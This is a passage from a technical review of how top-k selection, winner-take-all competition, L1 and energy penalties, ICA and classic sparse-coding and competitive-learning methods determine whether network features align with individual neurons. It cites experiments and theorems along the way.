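| Batch-wise selection | One neuron's activations on different inputs | Permutations | Varies |
| Local winner-take-all | Neurons in the same block | Permutations that keep blocks together | One per block |
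| Top-k with boosting | All neurons, adjusted for recent use | Permutations that move each usage record with its neuron | k |

The k-sparse autoencoder uses the plain top-k rule. Makhzani and Frey trained it with 1,000 hidden units on MNIST images of handwritten digits. With k = 100 the units learned very local features, and as k fell they learned longer strokes. At k = 10 the features were too global to divide a digit into parts. A simple classifier trained on the hidden activations had error rates of 1.54% at k = 40, 1.35% at k = 25 and 2.10% at k = 10. The best result came from keeping three times as many units for classification as in training.

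Makhzani and Frey also proved a condition under which selection picks the right units. Suppose an input is a sum of k unit-length dictionary directions with positive strengths, and let μ be the largest absolute inner product between any two different directions in the dictionary. If kμ is at most half the ratio of the weakest strength to the strongest, the k largest values of Wᵀx belong to exactly the directions in the input. For five directions of equal strength, μ can be at most 0.1. For perpendicular directions, μ is zero, so selection always succeeds. They argued that a network that reconstructs its data well must have learned directions different enough to meet this condition. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and good reconstruction does not prove that the selected units match the true components of the data.

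Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, ranked each neuron's activations across a batch of inputs, rather than ranking the neurons on one input. They kept the top few per cent of each neuron's activations and set the rest to zero. Each neuron is then active on a small share of inputs, but the number of active neurons varies from one input to the next. They proposed the rule as a replacement for the KL penalty. Because the rule never compares one neuron with another, each can have its own scale, as in a ReLU layer, but mixing two neurons still changes their rankings and so their outputs. At test time, Makhzani and Frey turned the selection off and used the ordinary ReLU activations.

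In their convolutional version, each hidden unit is a filter applied across the whole image. This version added a competition between positions by keeping only the strongest activation in each filter's map for each image. Without such a constraint, the filters they trained copied the input pixel by pixel, even with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a more recent method that keeps the k × m largest activations across all units and all m inputs in a batch, so some inputs can use more than k units and others fewer. After training, a fixed threshold determines which activations to keep, so the result for one input no longer depends on the other inputs in the batch.

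In *Compete to Compute*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues divided each layer into blocks, usually of two neurons, and kept only the largest value in each block, even if it was negative. With blocks of two, the layer selects exactly half of its neurons on every input, whereas two ReLU neurons can both be active or both be inactive. The rule favours the blocks as well as the individual axes. Two features that often occur together are better placed in different blocks, because only one neuron per block can pass on its value.

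A network of this kind had an error rate of 1.28% on MNIST, compared with 1.43% for a ReLU network. It also forgot less when trained on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, misclassifying about 6% of the first group, compared with about 17% for a ReLU network. Srivastava and colleagues attributed this to different inputs activating different sets of neurons.

A later paper, *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, 2014), tested how well the winning neurons alone identify a digit. A nearest-neighbour classifier that was given only the list of active neurons for each image, without their strengths, made 154 errors on 10,000 digits, compared with 142 for the network itself. But the result is not specific to winner-take-all competition, because a ReLU network did equally well on this test, with 158 errors for the classifier and 161 for the network. The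 test also used whole patterns of active neurons, and a pattern can identify a digit even if every neuron in it responds to several unrelated things.

### What changes compared with an L1 penalty

An L1 penalty lets the number of active neurons vary but penalizes each one in proportion to the size of its activation. A top-k rule instead fixes the number of active neurons and passes their activations through at full size, which avoids the shrinkage that L1 causes. However, it gives simple and complicated inputs the same number of active neurons. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes this as probably suboptimal, and BatchTopK relaxes this limitation.

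Networks can also overfit to the value of k they train with. In the same work, raising k slightly in a trained autoencoder improved reconstruction, but raising it further made reconstruction substantially worse. Training with two values of k together removed most of this problem but gave slightly worse results at the original k.

With top-k, the loss has no penalty on activation size, so the network gains nothing by shrinking its activations and enlarging the decoder's weights to compensate. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* therefore treats fixing the length of the decoder's weights as necessary under an L1 penalty but optional under top-k. The relative scale of different neurons still matters, because a neuron with larger incoming weights tends to win more often whether or not its feature is important.

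Selection also makes the layer's output discontinuous, so a tiny change in the input can cause a large jump. With k = 1, (1, 0.99) becomes (1, 0) and (0.99, 1) becomes (0, 1). In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) used these jumps to obstruct attackers who use gradients to find small changes to an image that fool a classifier. They also showed that the jumps grow as the share of active neurons shrinks.

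These jumps do not necessarily hinder training. In the two-feature example, tied candidates have the same absolute value, so discarding either gives the same error, and the error does not jump when the winner changes, even though the output does. This relies on the decoder's directions being perpendicular and equally long. In a general network, the error can jump too. Xiao and colleagues still trained deep image classifiers with the rule, and their only difficulty was that training became slow when the rule kept 20% of the neurons or fewer. They argue that changes in the weights cross a jump much less often than changes in the input do.

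### Neurons that never win

A neuron that loses on every input gets no gradient from the task and may never recover. Makhzani and Frey saw this when they used k = 15 from the start of training on MNIST. In the first few passes through the data, a few units each came to respond to a group of images. Those units then kept winning and improving while the rest stayed as they were. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that up to 90% of a sparse autoencoder's hidden units were dead when no countermeasures were used.

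A losing neuron can sometimes become active again more easily than a dead ReLU neuron. The ReLU neuron's input must rise above zero, while a neuron in a top-k layer or a winner-take-all block only has to exceed its competitors, whose values may fall during training. Srivastava and colleagues gave this as an advantage of their blocks over ReLU layers. But winners can also settle quickly. In one network they examined in the later paper, neurons switched on or off for up to 20% of the images between early passes through the data, and for fewer than 5% after about three passes.

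Dead neurons also weaken the preference for the neuron axes. In the extreme case, only k neurons stay active, so the layer selects the same k on every input and no longer has a preferred basis.

One remedy is annealing, or starting with a large k and lowering it during training. Makhzani and Frey reduced k steadily from 100 to 15 over the first half of training, then held it there, so that every unit had a good chance of winning early. Xiao and colleagues first trained with a larger share of active neurons, then lowered it in small steps, with two passes through the data after each. *TopK Language Models* describes a similar transition from dense to top-k activations. As a side effect, the pressure towards the axes is weak while k is large, so features can form in tilted directions and may have to turn towards the axes later, when k is small and fewer neurons receive gradients.

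Boosting instead changes the competition to favour neurons that have won less often. Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, kept a running average dᵢ of how often each neuron had won. Before ranking, they multiplied each neuron's value by

bᵢ = exp[β(k/n − dᵢ)],

where k/n is how often a neuron would win if all won equally often, and β sets the strength of the effect. The boosted values decide only which neurons win. The winners then pass on their original, unboosted values.

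For example, suppose k/n = 0.1 and β = 1.5, one of the values they used. A neuron that never wins has its value multiplied by 1.16, and one that always wins has its value multiplied by 0.26. The constant winner therefore needs a value about 4.5 times as large as the other neuron's to beat it. However, multiplication does not help a neuron whose value is negative on every input, because it only makes that value more negative.

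Ahmad and Scheinkman combined boosting with sparse weights. On clean MNIST images, their best sparse network was 99.09% accurate, slightly below the 99.31% of a comparable dense network. Across 11 levels of added noise, the sparse network classified about 104,000 of 110,000 images correctly, and the dense network about 97,000. A network with the same selection rule but ordinary dense weights in the hidden layer still classified about 100,000 correctly, so the gain did not depend entirely on the sparse weights.

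Boosting may work against single-meaning neurons when some features are more common than others. Suppose one neuron represents a feature present in half of all inputs. With the same settings, boosting multiplies that neuron's value by 0.55 for the ranking, so other neurons may win on inputs that this one matches best. The rule pushes neurons toward being active equally often, but in a layer with one neuron per feature, each neuron would be active as often as its feature occurs.

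Batch-wise selection keeps each neuron's own strongest activations in each batch, so neurons do not compete with one another to stay active. Makhzani and Frey gave this as the reason their filters did not die, although a ReLU unit that outputs zero for the whole batch would still receive no gradient.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* combined two other remedies. It initialized the encoder's weights as the transpose of the decoder's and added a small loss term that trained dead units to reconstruct whatever the live ones had missed. Only 7% of the 16 million hidden units in its largest autoencoder were dead at the end of training.

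## When sparsity determines the basis uniquely

Whether an L1 penalty or a top-k rule favours one feature per neuron depends on the data. No penalty on activations can recover the features for some data, but mathematicians have proved that for other data the sparsest description is the true one, apart from the order, sign and scale of its axes.

### Gaussian features

Take n independent Gaussian features with mean zero and the same variance σ². Their joint density depends only on the length of the feature vector, so a rotation leaves the distribution exactly as it was. Each neuron's average absolute activation is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, and the layer's expected L1 norm is

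nσ√(2/π)

at every rotation. The same goes for the expected error of a top-k layer, or any other average computed from the activations alone. In a finite sample one rotation will have the lowest penalty by chance, but a new sample would favour a different one.

If the variances differ, the L1 penalty is lowest when the features are aligned with the neurons. With variances of 4 and 1, the standard deviations add up to 3 when aligned. At 45 degrees, both neurons have a variance of 2.5 and the sum is 3.16. But here the penalty only picks out the directions of greatest and least variance, which principal component analysis (PCA) finds without using sparsity.

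This problem is much older than neural networks. Psychologists who used factor analysis to explain test scores by a few underlying abilities routinely rotated their factors to make them easier to interpret. Critics objected that the choice of rotation was arbitrary, and in 1956 Anderson and Rubin proved that all rotations of Gaussian factors fit the data equally well. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, answer the objection with Maxwell's 1860 theorem. Among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so any other distribution leaves some trace of the original axes in the data.

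An L1 penalty can be a misleading measure of that trace. Mixing independent features generally makes each neuron's activation closer to Gaussian, which can raise or lower its average absolute value. The table shows the expected L1 norm for two independent features of variance 1. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by its squared variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for distributions with heavier tails.

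| Distribution of each feature | Kurtosis | L1 norm when aligned | L1 norm at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Laplace (two-sided exponential) | 6 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| Zero 90% of the time, otherwise Gaussian | 30 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

### Recovering the axes from non-Gaussian data

Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for linear coordinates that are as independent as possible. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that an invertible linear mixture of independent sources determines those sources up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian. Two Gaussian sources rescaled to equal variance remain independent under any rotation in their plane, so the mixture can't determine them. Uniform sources meet Comon's condition, so ICA can recover them even though an L1 penalty would mix them. A sparsity penalty recovers features correctly only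 when they are sparse enough.

Varimax, the most popular rotation in factor analysis, has a similar limitation. Suppose many students take an exam with many questions, and PCA reduces their answers to two scores per student. Varimax then chooses the axes for those two scores, and an analyst might find that one axis matches linguistic ability and the other mathematical ability. If uᵢⱼ is student i's score on axis j, varimax maximises

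Σⱼ [average of uᵢⱼ⁴ − (average of uᵢⱼ²)²],

where the averages run over students. When the PCA scores all have the same scale, the second term is the same at every rotation, so varimax simply maximises the fourth powers. For a given variance, these are largest when a few scores are large and most are near zero.

Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax recovers independent factors, up to order and sign, if their kurtosis is above 3. They also show that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time meets this condition, whatever values it takes otherwise. They tried the method on 300,000 *New York Times* articles, each represented by which of about 100,000 words it contained. Plots of the principal components showed streaks radiating at various angles, and varimax rotated the streaks onto the axes. A network layer may have thousands of features, some only slightly non-Gaussian. For these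 harder cases, Han (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, derives conditions under which varimax succeeds or fails as the number of factors grows and the kurtosis approaches 3.

The result closest to an L1 activation penalty is in *Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009). They write the data as Y = ΦX, where the columns of Φ are dictionary directions and X holds the coefficients. In an autoencoder, Φ would be the decoder's weights and X the activations. They look for the dictionary with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients among all those that reproduce the data exactly. They fix the length of each column at 1 so that the sum can't be reduced just by scaling the columns up and the coefficients down.

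In their model each coefficient is non-zero with probability p, independently of the others, and has a Gaussian value when non-zero. Suppose the dictionary has K columns, the data have K dimensions, and the columns are close enough to perpendicular. Then, once the number of samples exceeds a constant times K log K, the true dictionary is with high probability a local minimum of the L1 cost, up to the order and sign of its columns.

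Two perpendicular features show why this works. If their strengths have variance 1 when they are on, rotating them by θ gives an expected penalty of

√(2/π) [2p(1 − p)(cos θ + sin θ) + 2p²]

for θ between 0 and 90 degrees. Inputs with both features on contribute the second term, which doesn't depend on the angle because a pair of Gaussian strengths has no preferred direction. Only inputs with one feature on favour a particular rotation, and they favour the neuron axes. The aligned arrangement therefore has the lowest penalty for every p strictly between 0 and 1. When both features had a fixed strength of 1, it lost this advantage at p = 0.586, so how common the features are is only part of the matter.

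Gribonval and Schnass tested a similar case with 1,000 points in two dimensions and p = 0.7, so about half the points had both features on. The objective function had no minima except at the true dictionary and its reordered version. In higher dimensions, their theorem does not rule out other local minima. Because the objective is not convex, a training run with a poor starting point could end in one.

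### Non-negative activations with an energy cost

Features can align with individual neurons even without sparsity. As the earlier example with two uniform features showed, an L2 activation penalty can favour this alignment when activations must be non-negative. Whittington and colleagues explain why with a general argument.

Let neuron j compute zⱼ = Σₖ Mⱼₖeₖ + bⱼ, where the features eₖ are independent, have mean zero and variance σ², and range from −a to a. A neuron's average squared activation is its variance plus the square of its mean, and its mean is the constant bⱼ. Since independent features can all take their worst values together, bⱼ must be at least a Σₖ |Mⱼₖ| to keep the neuron non-negative. The lowest possible energy, meaning the average squared length of the activation vector, is therefore

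σ² Σⱼₖ Mⱼₖ² + a² Σⱼ (Σₖ |Mⱼₖ|)².

Rotation doesn't change the first term. The second contains the L1 norm of each neuron's weights from the features, so the non-negativity constraint has turned a rotation-invariant penalty on activations into a penalty on weights that depends on the axes. Expanding the square gives terms |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ| for different features k and l, which are all zero only when no neuron represents more than one feature, though several neurons may still represent the same feature.

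The argument requires the features to be bounded, but they can have any density. It also assumes that activations are linear in the features. Whittington and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on inputs made by cubing mixtures of six uniform factors. The early layers, which had to undo the cubing, kept the factors mixed, and only the later layers separated them.

This route does not require the features to be independent. Dorrell and colleagues give an exact condition, which can be drawn for two uncorrelated features with mean zero, whose lowest values are both −a and whose highest are at least a. With each input plotted as a point, the optimal representation gives each neuron a single feature exactly when the smallest convex shape containing all the points encloses the circle of radius a around the origin. If the features are correlated, the circle becomes an ellipse.

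A full square passes the test, and its corners extend further than the test requires. If we trim all four corners equally, single-feature neurons remain optimal until the square becomes a regular octagon, whose sides all touch the circle. Data that fill a disc of radius a favor no arrangement, since the disc is the same at every rotation.

Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in a nonlinear network. They trained it on images with a single lit pixel to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. With a ReLU and penalties on activations and weights, the hidden neurons separated the two answers when all combinations were equally common. Removing corner combinations, such as the lowest value of both answers together, made the neurons mix the two answers, but removing the diagonal combinations did not. Correlating the answers while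 keeping every combination possible caused less mixing than removing corners did, for the same amount of dependence between the answers.

### A theorem for classifiers and how training compares

When the inputs are an arbitrary nonlinear function of independent features, independence alone cannot identify the features. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) solve this problem by training a classifier, whose labels provide the missing information.

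In the model, the features are non-negative and, within each class, independent and exponentially distributed. The classes are equally common, and the features have the same entropy, a measure of spread, in every class. An unknown invertible function turns the features into inputs. The network has exactly as many neurons as there are features, and a linear layer computes class probabilities from the neurons' activations.

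The proof has two stages. In this model, the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is a linear function of the features. A classifier that minimizes the loss must reproduce these ratios through its linear readout. Because it has only as many neurons as there are features, its activations must be h = Az, where z is the feature vector and A is some invertible matrix.

So far A could mix the features in any way. Zhou and Klindt add two constraints. They require non-negative activations, so A cannot have negative entries, and they fix the total variance of the activations within classes at C. Because an exponential variable's standard deviation equals its mean, the energy (the average squared length of the activations) equals 2C plus a sum of terms proportional to AⱼᵢAⱼₖ, for pairs of different features i and k. None of these terms can be negative, so the energy is lowest when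 they are all zero, in which case each neuron carries exactly one feature.

Exponential features are almost never exactly zero, although Zhou and Klindt describe them as sparse. Their energy penalty is also L2, so the theorem does not directly cover an L1 penalty or a top-k layer.

It also describes the best solution, which training may not reach. In their experiments, an encoder with a ReLU output had to recover five features from data with 100 classes. They measured alignment by pairing each neuron with one feature and averaging the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. They did ten runs of a million updates each.

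| Weight decay | Runs that reached 0.90 | Median final score | Median updates to reach 0.90, where reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 0.878 | 640,000 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 0.946 | 569,000 |
| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0.993 | 297,000 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 | 133,500 |

Even the runs that failed to align had recovered the features almost perfectly up to a linear map, so classification was not the obstacle. The networks had represented the features in the wrong coordinates, and with only five neurons they took hundreds of thousands of updates to correct this.

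Zhou and Klindt then relaxed the assumptions one at a time, with weight decay at 0.03. Moderate dependence between features, with a correlation parameter of 0.5, had little effect on the score, which was 0.968 compared with 0.994 in the reference runs. Randomly flipping the sign of each feature lowered the score to 0.770 when done 10% of the time and to 0.049 when done half the time.

More surprisingly, replacing the ReLU with a plain linear output still gave 0.968. The theorem can't explain this because it requires non-negative activations, and weight decay alone can't because it penalises all rotations of a linear layer equally. Adam may be the cause. Zhou and Klindt used it, and Elhage and colleagues suspected it of creating preferred axes in the residual stream. If so, some of the alignment in the ReLU runs may also come from Adam.

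### What the nonlinearity can settle alone

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) ask when two networks that solve the same task must have matching neurons. Their answer depends on the bend in the ReLU, not on sparsity or an energy cost.

The values entering the next layer change slope when a ReLU neuron's input crosses zero. Suppose an invertible linear map, plus a constant, converts one network's values into another's, both before the ReLU and at the next layer. Such a map cannot create or remove a change in slope, so these changes must occur at the same inputs in both networks. Each neuron that produces one therefore has a partner in the other network that differs from it only by scale and possibly sign.

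This applies only to neurons whose bend the task uses. Their inputs must cross zero on the data, and the next layer must use their outputs. The ReLU neurons from the first section that stored a and b at 45 degrees don't qualify, because their inputs were never negative. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of used neurons with which a network of the given design can solve it. In a layer of width d, at least m/d of the neurons must then have partners. For a task that needs at least 384 of 512 neurons, that fraction is 75%.

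A second theorem assumes agreement only at the final layer. If the networks have no redundant neurons, their earlier layers must also agree, except for a set of parameter values with probability zero. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks lack redundant neurons and whether training tends to lead to the exceptional values. In transformers, their results apply to the neurons of the MLP layers but not to the coordinates of the residual stream.

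Neurons can match across two networks without representing meaningful features. For example, two networks that compute xy by squaring might both have neurons for x + y and x − y but none for x. So if two networks trained with a top-k rule have similar neurons, that is weak evidence that the rule found the true features, because the activation function could produce the same similarity without the rule.

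### Correlated features and too few neurons

Features in real data often occur together, and the L1 penalty can then be lower for a basis that mixes them, even when they are rare. Suppose again that two features have a fixed strength of 1, but are now dependent. Let q be the probability that exactly one is on and r the probability that both are. The expected penalty is q + 2r when the features are aligned with the neurons and √2(q + r) when they are at 45 degrees. Alignment has the lower penalty only if both features are on in less than about 41% of the inputs that contain either. Two features that each appear once in 10,000 inputs, but usually together, would have a lower penalty in the tilted arrangement, where one neuron represents their sum.

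The recovery theorems of Gribonval and Schnass, Whittington and colleagues, and Zhou and Klindt all assume at least as many neurons as features. Zhou and Klindt also prove that when a classifier has fewer neurons than the number of independent feature combinations its task depends on, the best activations are in general not even linear in the features. In a test with eight such combinations, a nonlinear encoder predicted the labels better than a linear one with two, four and six neurons, and equally well with eight or more.

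A layer with fewer neurons than features may still preserve sparse features if the task depends on only a few combinations of them. Zhou and Klindt gave a network eight neurons and a task that depended on eight combinations of 16 features. Sparse coding can then recover all 16 features from the activations if no two sparse sets of feature values produce the same activations. A dictionary fitted to the activations without access to the features scored about 0.86 when one feature was on at a time, and less when two or three were. Like a sparse autoencoder, the dictionary does not depend on the neuron axes, so its success gives no reason to expect any feature to correspond to a single neuron.

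## Competitive learning, lateral inhibition and sparse coding before deep learning

From the 1970s to the 1990s, researchers who modelled the brain built networks in which single units came to represent single features. Most of these networks had one layer and trained without labels, and many adjusted each connection using only the activity at its two ends. Some of the training data had known parts, such as the individual lines in an image, so one can compare the features the units learned with those parts.

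### Moving the winner towards the input

In competitive learning, each unit j has a vector of weights wⱼ, and each input x changes the weights of only one unit.

1. Compute wⱼ·x for every unit.
2. The unit with the largest value wins, and the others output zero.
3. Replace the winner's weights by wⱼ + g(x − wⱼ), where g is a small learning rate.

With g = 0.1, for example, a winner with weights (0.6, 0.8) moves to (0.64, 0.72) after the input (1, 0). If all the weight vectors have the same length, the winner is also the unit whose weights are closest to the input, because ‖x − wⱼ‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖wⱼ‖² − 2wⱼ·x. A unit's weights stop changing, on average, when they equal the mean of the inputs it wins. The standard clustering method k-means stops under the same condition, so competitive learning is a version of k-means that processes one input at a time.

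Like a top-1 layer, this rule privileges the unit axes. Each unit represents a cluster of inputs, but it is meaningful only if that cluster matches a feature.

An early model of the visual cortex used a looser kind of competition. In *Self-Organization of Orientation Sensitive Cells in the Striate Cortex*, von der Malsburg (1973) simulated 169 excitatory and 169 inhibitory cells, with input from 19 fibres, to explain why cortical cells respond to lines of particular orientations. The stimuli were bars at nine orientations, and each bar activated seven fibres. Active excitatory cells excited their immediate neighbours and, through the inhibitory cells, suppressed cells slightly further away, so small groups of cells won together. After each bar, Hebbian learning strengthened the connections from active fibres to active cells. The model then rescaled each cell's incoming weights to keep their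 sum constant, so unused connections weakened.

The table counts the excitatory cells by their responses. One round of training presented all nine bars once.

| Rounds of training | No response | One range of neighbouring orientations | Separate ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 87 | 70 |
| 20 | 43 | 118 | 8 |
| 100 | 21 | 147 | 1 |

Training almost eliminated the cells that responded to separate ranges of orientations. Of the final 147 selective cells, 132 responded to two to four neighbouring orientations, so training did not produce one cell per bar. About half of all the cells were already selective before training. Neighbouring bars share fibres, so a cell with random weights that responds to one bar tends to respond to the next. A count of selective units therefore means little without the same count for an untrained network.

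The connections between cells were fixed, but they still affected the outcome. In 20 cells, inhibition suppressed a second range of orientations. One cell was silent for the first 20 rounds, then began to learn when excitation from its neighbours pushed it over its threshold. Top-k layers have no such mechanism for reviving dead units.

In 1985, Rumelhart and Zipser studied a simpler version in which exactly one unit in each group won. The learning rule removed a fixed fraction of the weight from each of the winner's input lines and divided the total among the active ones. Once training settles, the weight on a line is proportional to the probability that the line is active when the unit wins, provided that all inputs have the same number of active lines.

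Rumelhart and Zipser (1985) trained groups of competing units on images of the letter pairs AA, AB, BA and BB. In some runs, a group of two units divided the pairs by their first letter, and in others by their second. In a group of four, each unit learned one whole pair. What a unit learned to represent therefore depended on the data, the number of competing units and chance.

Another experiment used the six horizontal and six vertical lines of a 6 × 6 grid. Rumelhart and Zipser hoped that one of two units would respond to the horizontal lines and the other to the vertical ones. Instead, each unit typically responded to three horizontal and three vertical lines.

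The rule could not have produced the intended division, with one unit winning all the horizontal lines and the other all the vertical ones. Every pixel lies on exactly one horizontal and one vertical line, so both units would end up with equal weights on every pixel, and neither would have an advantage on any line. In the mixed division, each unit wins three horizontal and three vertical lines. It has double weight on the nine pixels where its own lines cross, single weight on 18 others and none on the remaining nine. Its total input is three times as large for its own lines as for the other unit's, so the division is stable.

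Competitive learning groups inputs that overlap. Two parallel lines share no pixels, but every horizontal line crosses every vertical one, so the same unit can come to respond to lines of both orientations. Someone looking for orientation detectors would call such units polysemantic, although only one is active at a time. Rumelhart and Zipser got units that distinguished the two orientations only by adding a second pattern to each image that indicated the orientation, and by using larger groups of units and another layer.

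### Földiák's network for several features at once

A layer with one winner can't represent several parts of an image with separate units. Peter Földiák's 1990 network allows any number of units to be active, and he tested it on what became known as the bars problem. Each 8 × 8 pixel image can contain any of eight horizontal and eight vertical bars, each appearing independently with probability 1/8. The bars can form 65,536 combinations, and about 61% of images contain two or more bars.

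The network has 16 units. Unit i receives the input

Σⱼ qᵢⱼxⱼ − Σⱼ vᵢⱼyⱼ − tᵢ,

where xⱼ is pixel j, yⱼ is the output of another unit, qᵢⱼ and vᵢⱼ are the strengths of the excitatory and inhibitory connections, and tᵢ is a threshold. A steep S-shaped function turns this input into an output near 0 or 1. Because the units inhibit one another, the network has to run until their outputs settle. University of Miyazaki's *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)* (2009), a set of lecture notes on the network, gives three learning rules. With inhibition written as a positive number, they are

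- Δqᵢⱼ = β yᵢ(xⱼ − qᵢⱼ),
- Δvᵢⱼ = α(yᵢyⱼ − p²),
- Δtᵢ = γ(yᵢ − p).

Here α, β and γ are learning rates, and p is how often each unit should be active. The first rule applies the competitive learning rule to every active unit. The second is called anti-Hebbian because it strengthens the inhibition between units that are active together more often than independent units would be. The third raises a unit's threshold when the unit is active too often and lowers it when the unit is active too rarely.

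Suppose p is 1/8 and two units respond to the same bar. They are both active on one image in eight, whereas independent units would both be active on one in 64. The inhibition between them grows until one stops responding to that bar. Its threshold then falls, so it can respond to something else and learn from it.

After 1,200 images, each unit's weights matched a single bar, so each unit represented one feature. The units had learned to separate the bars without labels, even though most images contained several.

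The set-up was favourable, though, because there were as many units as bars and all the bars were equally common, so one target rate suited every unit. The Miyazaki notes include a student exercise on what happens with eight or 30 units, or when some patterns appear more often than others. The problem is still used, for example in *Bar Learning problem*, a tutorial for the neural simulation software ANNarchy.

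Lateral inhibition alone can't explain the alignment. If the outputs were linear functions of the input, uncorrelated and equal in variance, they would stay uncorrelated after any rotation, so a rule that only removes pairwise correlations would not favour the bars. Something else must favour particular axes, and the candidates here are the steep output function and the thresholds that keep activity low. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, notes that the algorithm can detect more than pairwise correlations. According to Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020), the many networks that followed his also combine learned inhibition with nonlinear Hebbian rules. The inhibition makes the units differ from each other, and the nonlinear rules favour directions in which the data are far from Gaussian.

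Földiák's second test used images with no obvious list of true features. He trained 16 units on 120-pixel images of 82 characters, which appeared as often as they do in English text. The trained network produced only 48 different output patterns, so some characters shared one. For example, k, B, R and F all activated the same two units. No pattern had more than four active units, and common characters tended to activate fewer units than rare ones.

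The network lost little information because the characters it merged were mostly rare. The characters carry 4.34 bits on average and the output patterns 4.22. If the 16 units had been independent, with the same individual activity rates, the output would have carried 5.86 bits. Some dependence therefore remained, but far less than among the pixels, for which the same calculation gives 24.14 bits. The code was sparse and fairly efficient, but we can't infer from either property what any one unit represented.

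### Sparse coding of natural images

Sparse coding starts from a cost function instead of a set of learning rules. The best-known example dates from 1996. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described each image patch x as a weighted sum of learned patterns φᵢ, called basis functions, and minimised

‖x − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ).

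The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the coefficients aᵢ. They tried several functions for S, including |a|, which gives an L1 penalty, and log(1 + a²), the Student-t penalty from the L1 section. In a neural interpretation, each coefficient is the activity of one unit.

Training alternates between inference and learning. Inference keeps the basis functions fixed and adjusts the coefficients for each patch until the cost stops falling. Learning keeps the coefficients fixed and changes each φᵢ in proportion to the average of aᵢ(x − x̂), where x̂ is the reconstruction. This resembles a Hebbian rule in which the input is the reconstruction error.

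Olshausen and Field adjusted the length of each basis function to keep the variance of its coefficient near a target, so that training could not lower the sparsity penalty just by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the basis functions to compensate (see the L1 section).

They trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from photographs of natural scenes. Most of the learned functions were striped patterns, each confined to a small part of the patch, with a particular orientation and stripe width. Olshausen (2004), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, describes them as localised, oriented and bandpass (selective for a certain range of stripe widths). Simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex, have the same three properties.

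By contrast, Olshausen and Field (1996) show that the principal components of 8 × 8 patches of natural scenes are not localised and, as a set, do not resemble simple cells. PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, and in natural scenes these depend mainly on how far apart the pixels are, wherever they lie in the patch. The components are therefore close to waves that extend across the whole patch.

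An edge occupies only part of a patch, so representing it takes many of these waves but only a few local functions. The extreme case is a patch of 64 pixels with a single bright pixel. Rotating from pixel coordinates to a system whose patterns all spread evenly over the patch makes the L1 norm eight times as large.

A sparsity penalty does not always produce local features. When Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm on artificial images made from known components, it found whichever components were sparse in the data, local or not. It learned single pixels when the images were sums of a few randomly chosen pixels, and gratings when they were sums of a few gratings that covered the whole patch.

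Photographs have no list of true components to compare the learned features with, and the units' resemblance to simple cells is better evidence about the brain than about whether each unit has one meaning. For example, a linear edge filter can respond equally to a faint edge at its preferred orientation and a strong edge at a slightly different one.

### Whitened images leave only a rotation to choose

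In 1997 Bell and Sejnowski used ICA to obtain similar filters from natural images. Their comparison with other methods is the closest precedent for asking whether one set of neuron axes is better than rotated versions of it.

Let C be the covariance matrix of the image patches. Whitening means applying a matrix V for which VCVᵀ is the identity, so that the outputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. If R is a rotation, the matrix RV whitens the data as well, because

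(RV)C(RV)ᵀ = R(VCVᵀ)Rᵀ = RRᵀ,

which is again the identity. The converse also holds. If W is any other square matrix that whitens the data, then W = RV for some rotation R. Once the outputs have to be uncorrelated and equal in variance, only the rotation remains to be chosen, and correlations give no information about it. PCA can't help either, because every direction in whitened data has the same variance.

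Bell and Sejnowski compared three sets of 144 filters on patches of 12 × 12 pixels. Each set removes the correlations between its outputs. The PCA filters were waves that covered the whole patch. The symmetric whitening matrix C^(−½) gave small spots with a surround of the opposite sign, which are local but have no orientation. ICA gave local, oriented edge filters, and their outputs were the sparsest. Apart from scaling and imperfect training, the three sets are rotations of each other in the whitened space. They carry the same information, so the edge filters differ from the others in the shape of their output distributions.

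Olshausen's note makes the link to sparse coding explicit by treating the cost function as a probability model. If the coefficients are independent, with probability densities proportional to exp(−λS(a)) and suitable scaling, then the lowest-cost coefficients for a patch are also the most probable. An L1 penalty corresponds to the Laplace distribution, a heavy-tailed distribution whose axes sparsity can recover. The model becomes a form of ICA when it has as many basis functions as input dimensions and no reconstruction error.

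### More basis functions than dimensions

The comparison between rotations no longer works when a code is overcomplete, meaning that it has more basis functions than the data have dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997) point out in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* that the basis functions then overlap and are not linearly independent. Many different sets of coefficients can therefore reconstruct the same patch, and the sparsity penalty determines which set is used.

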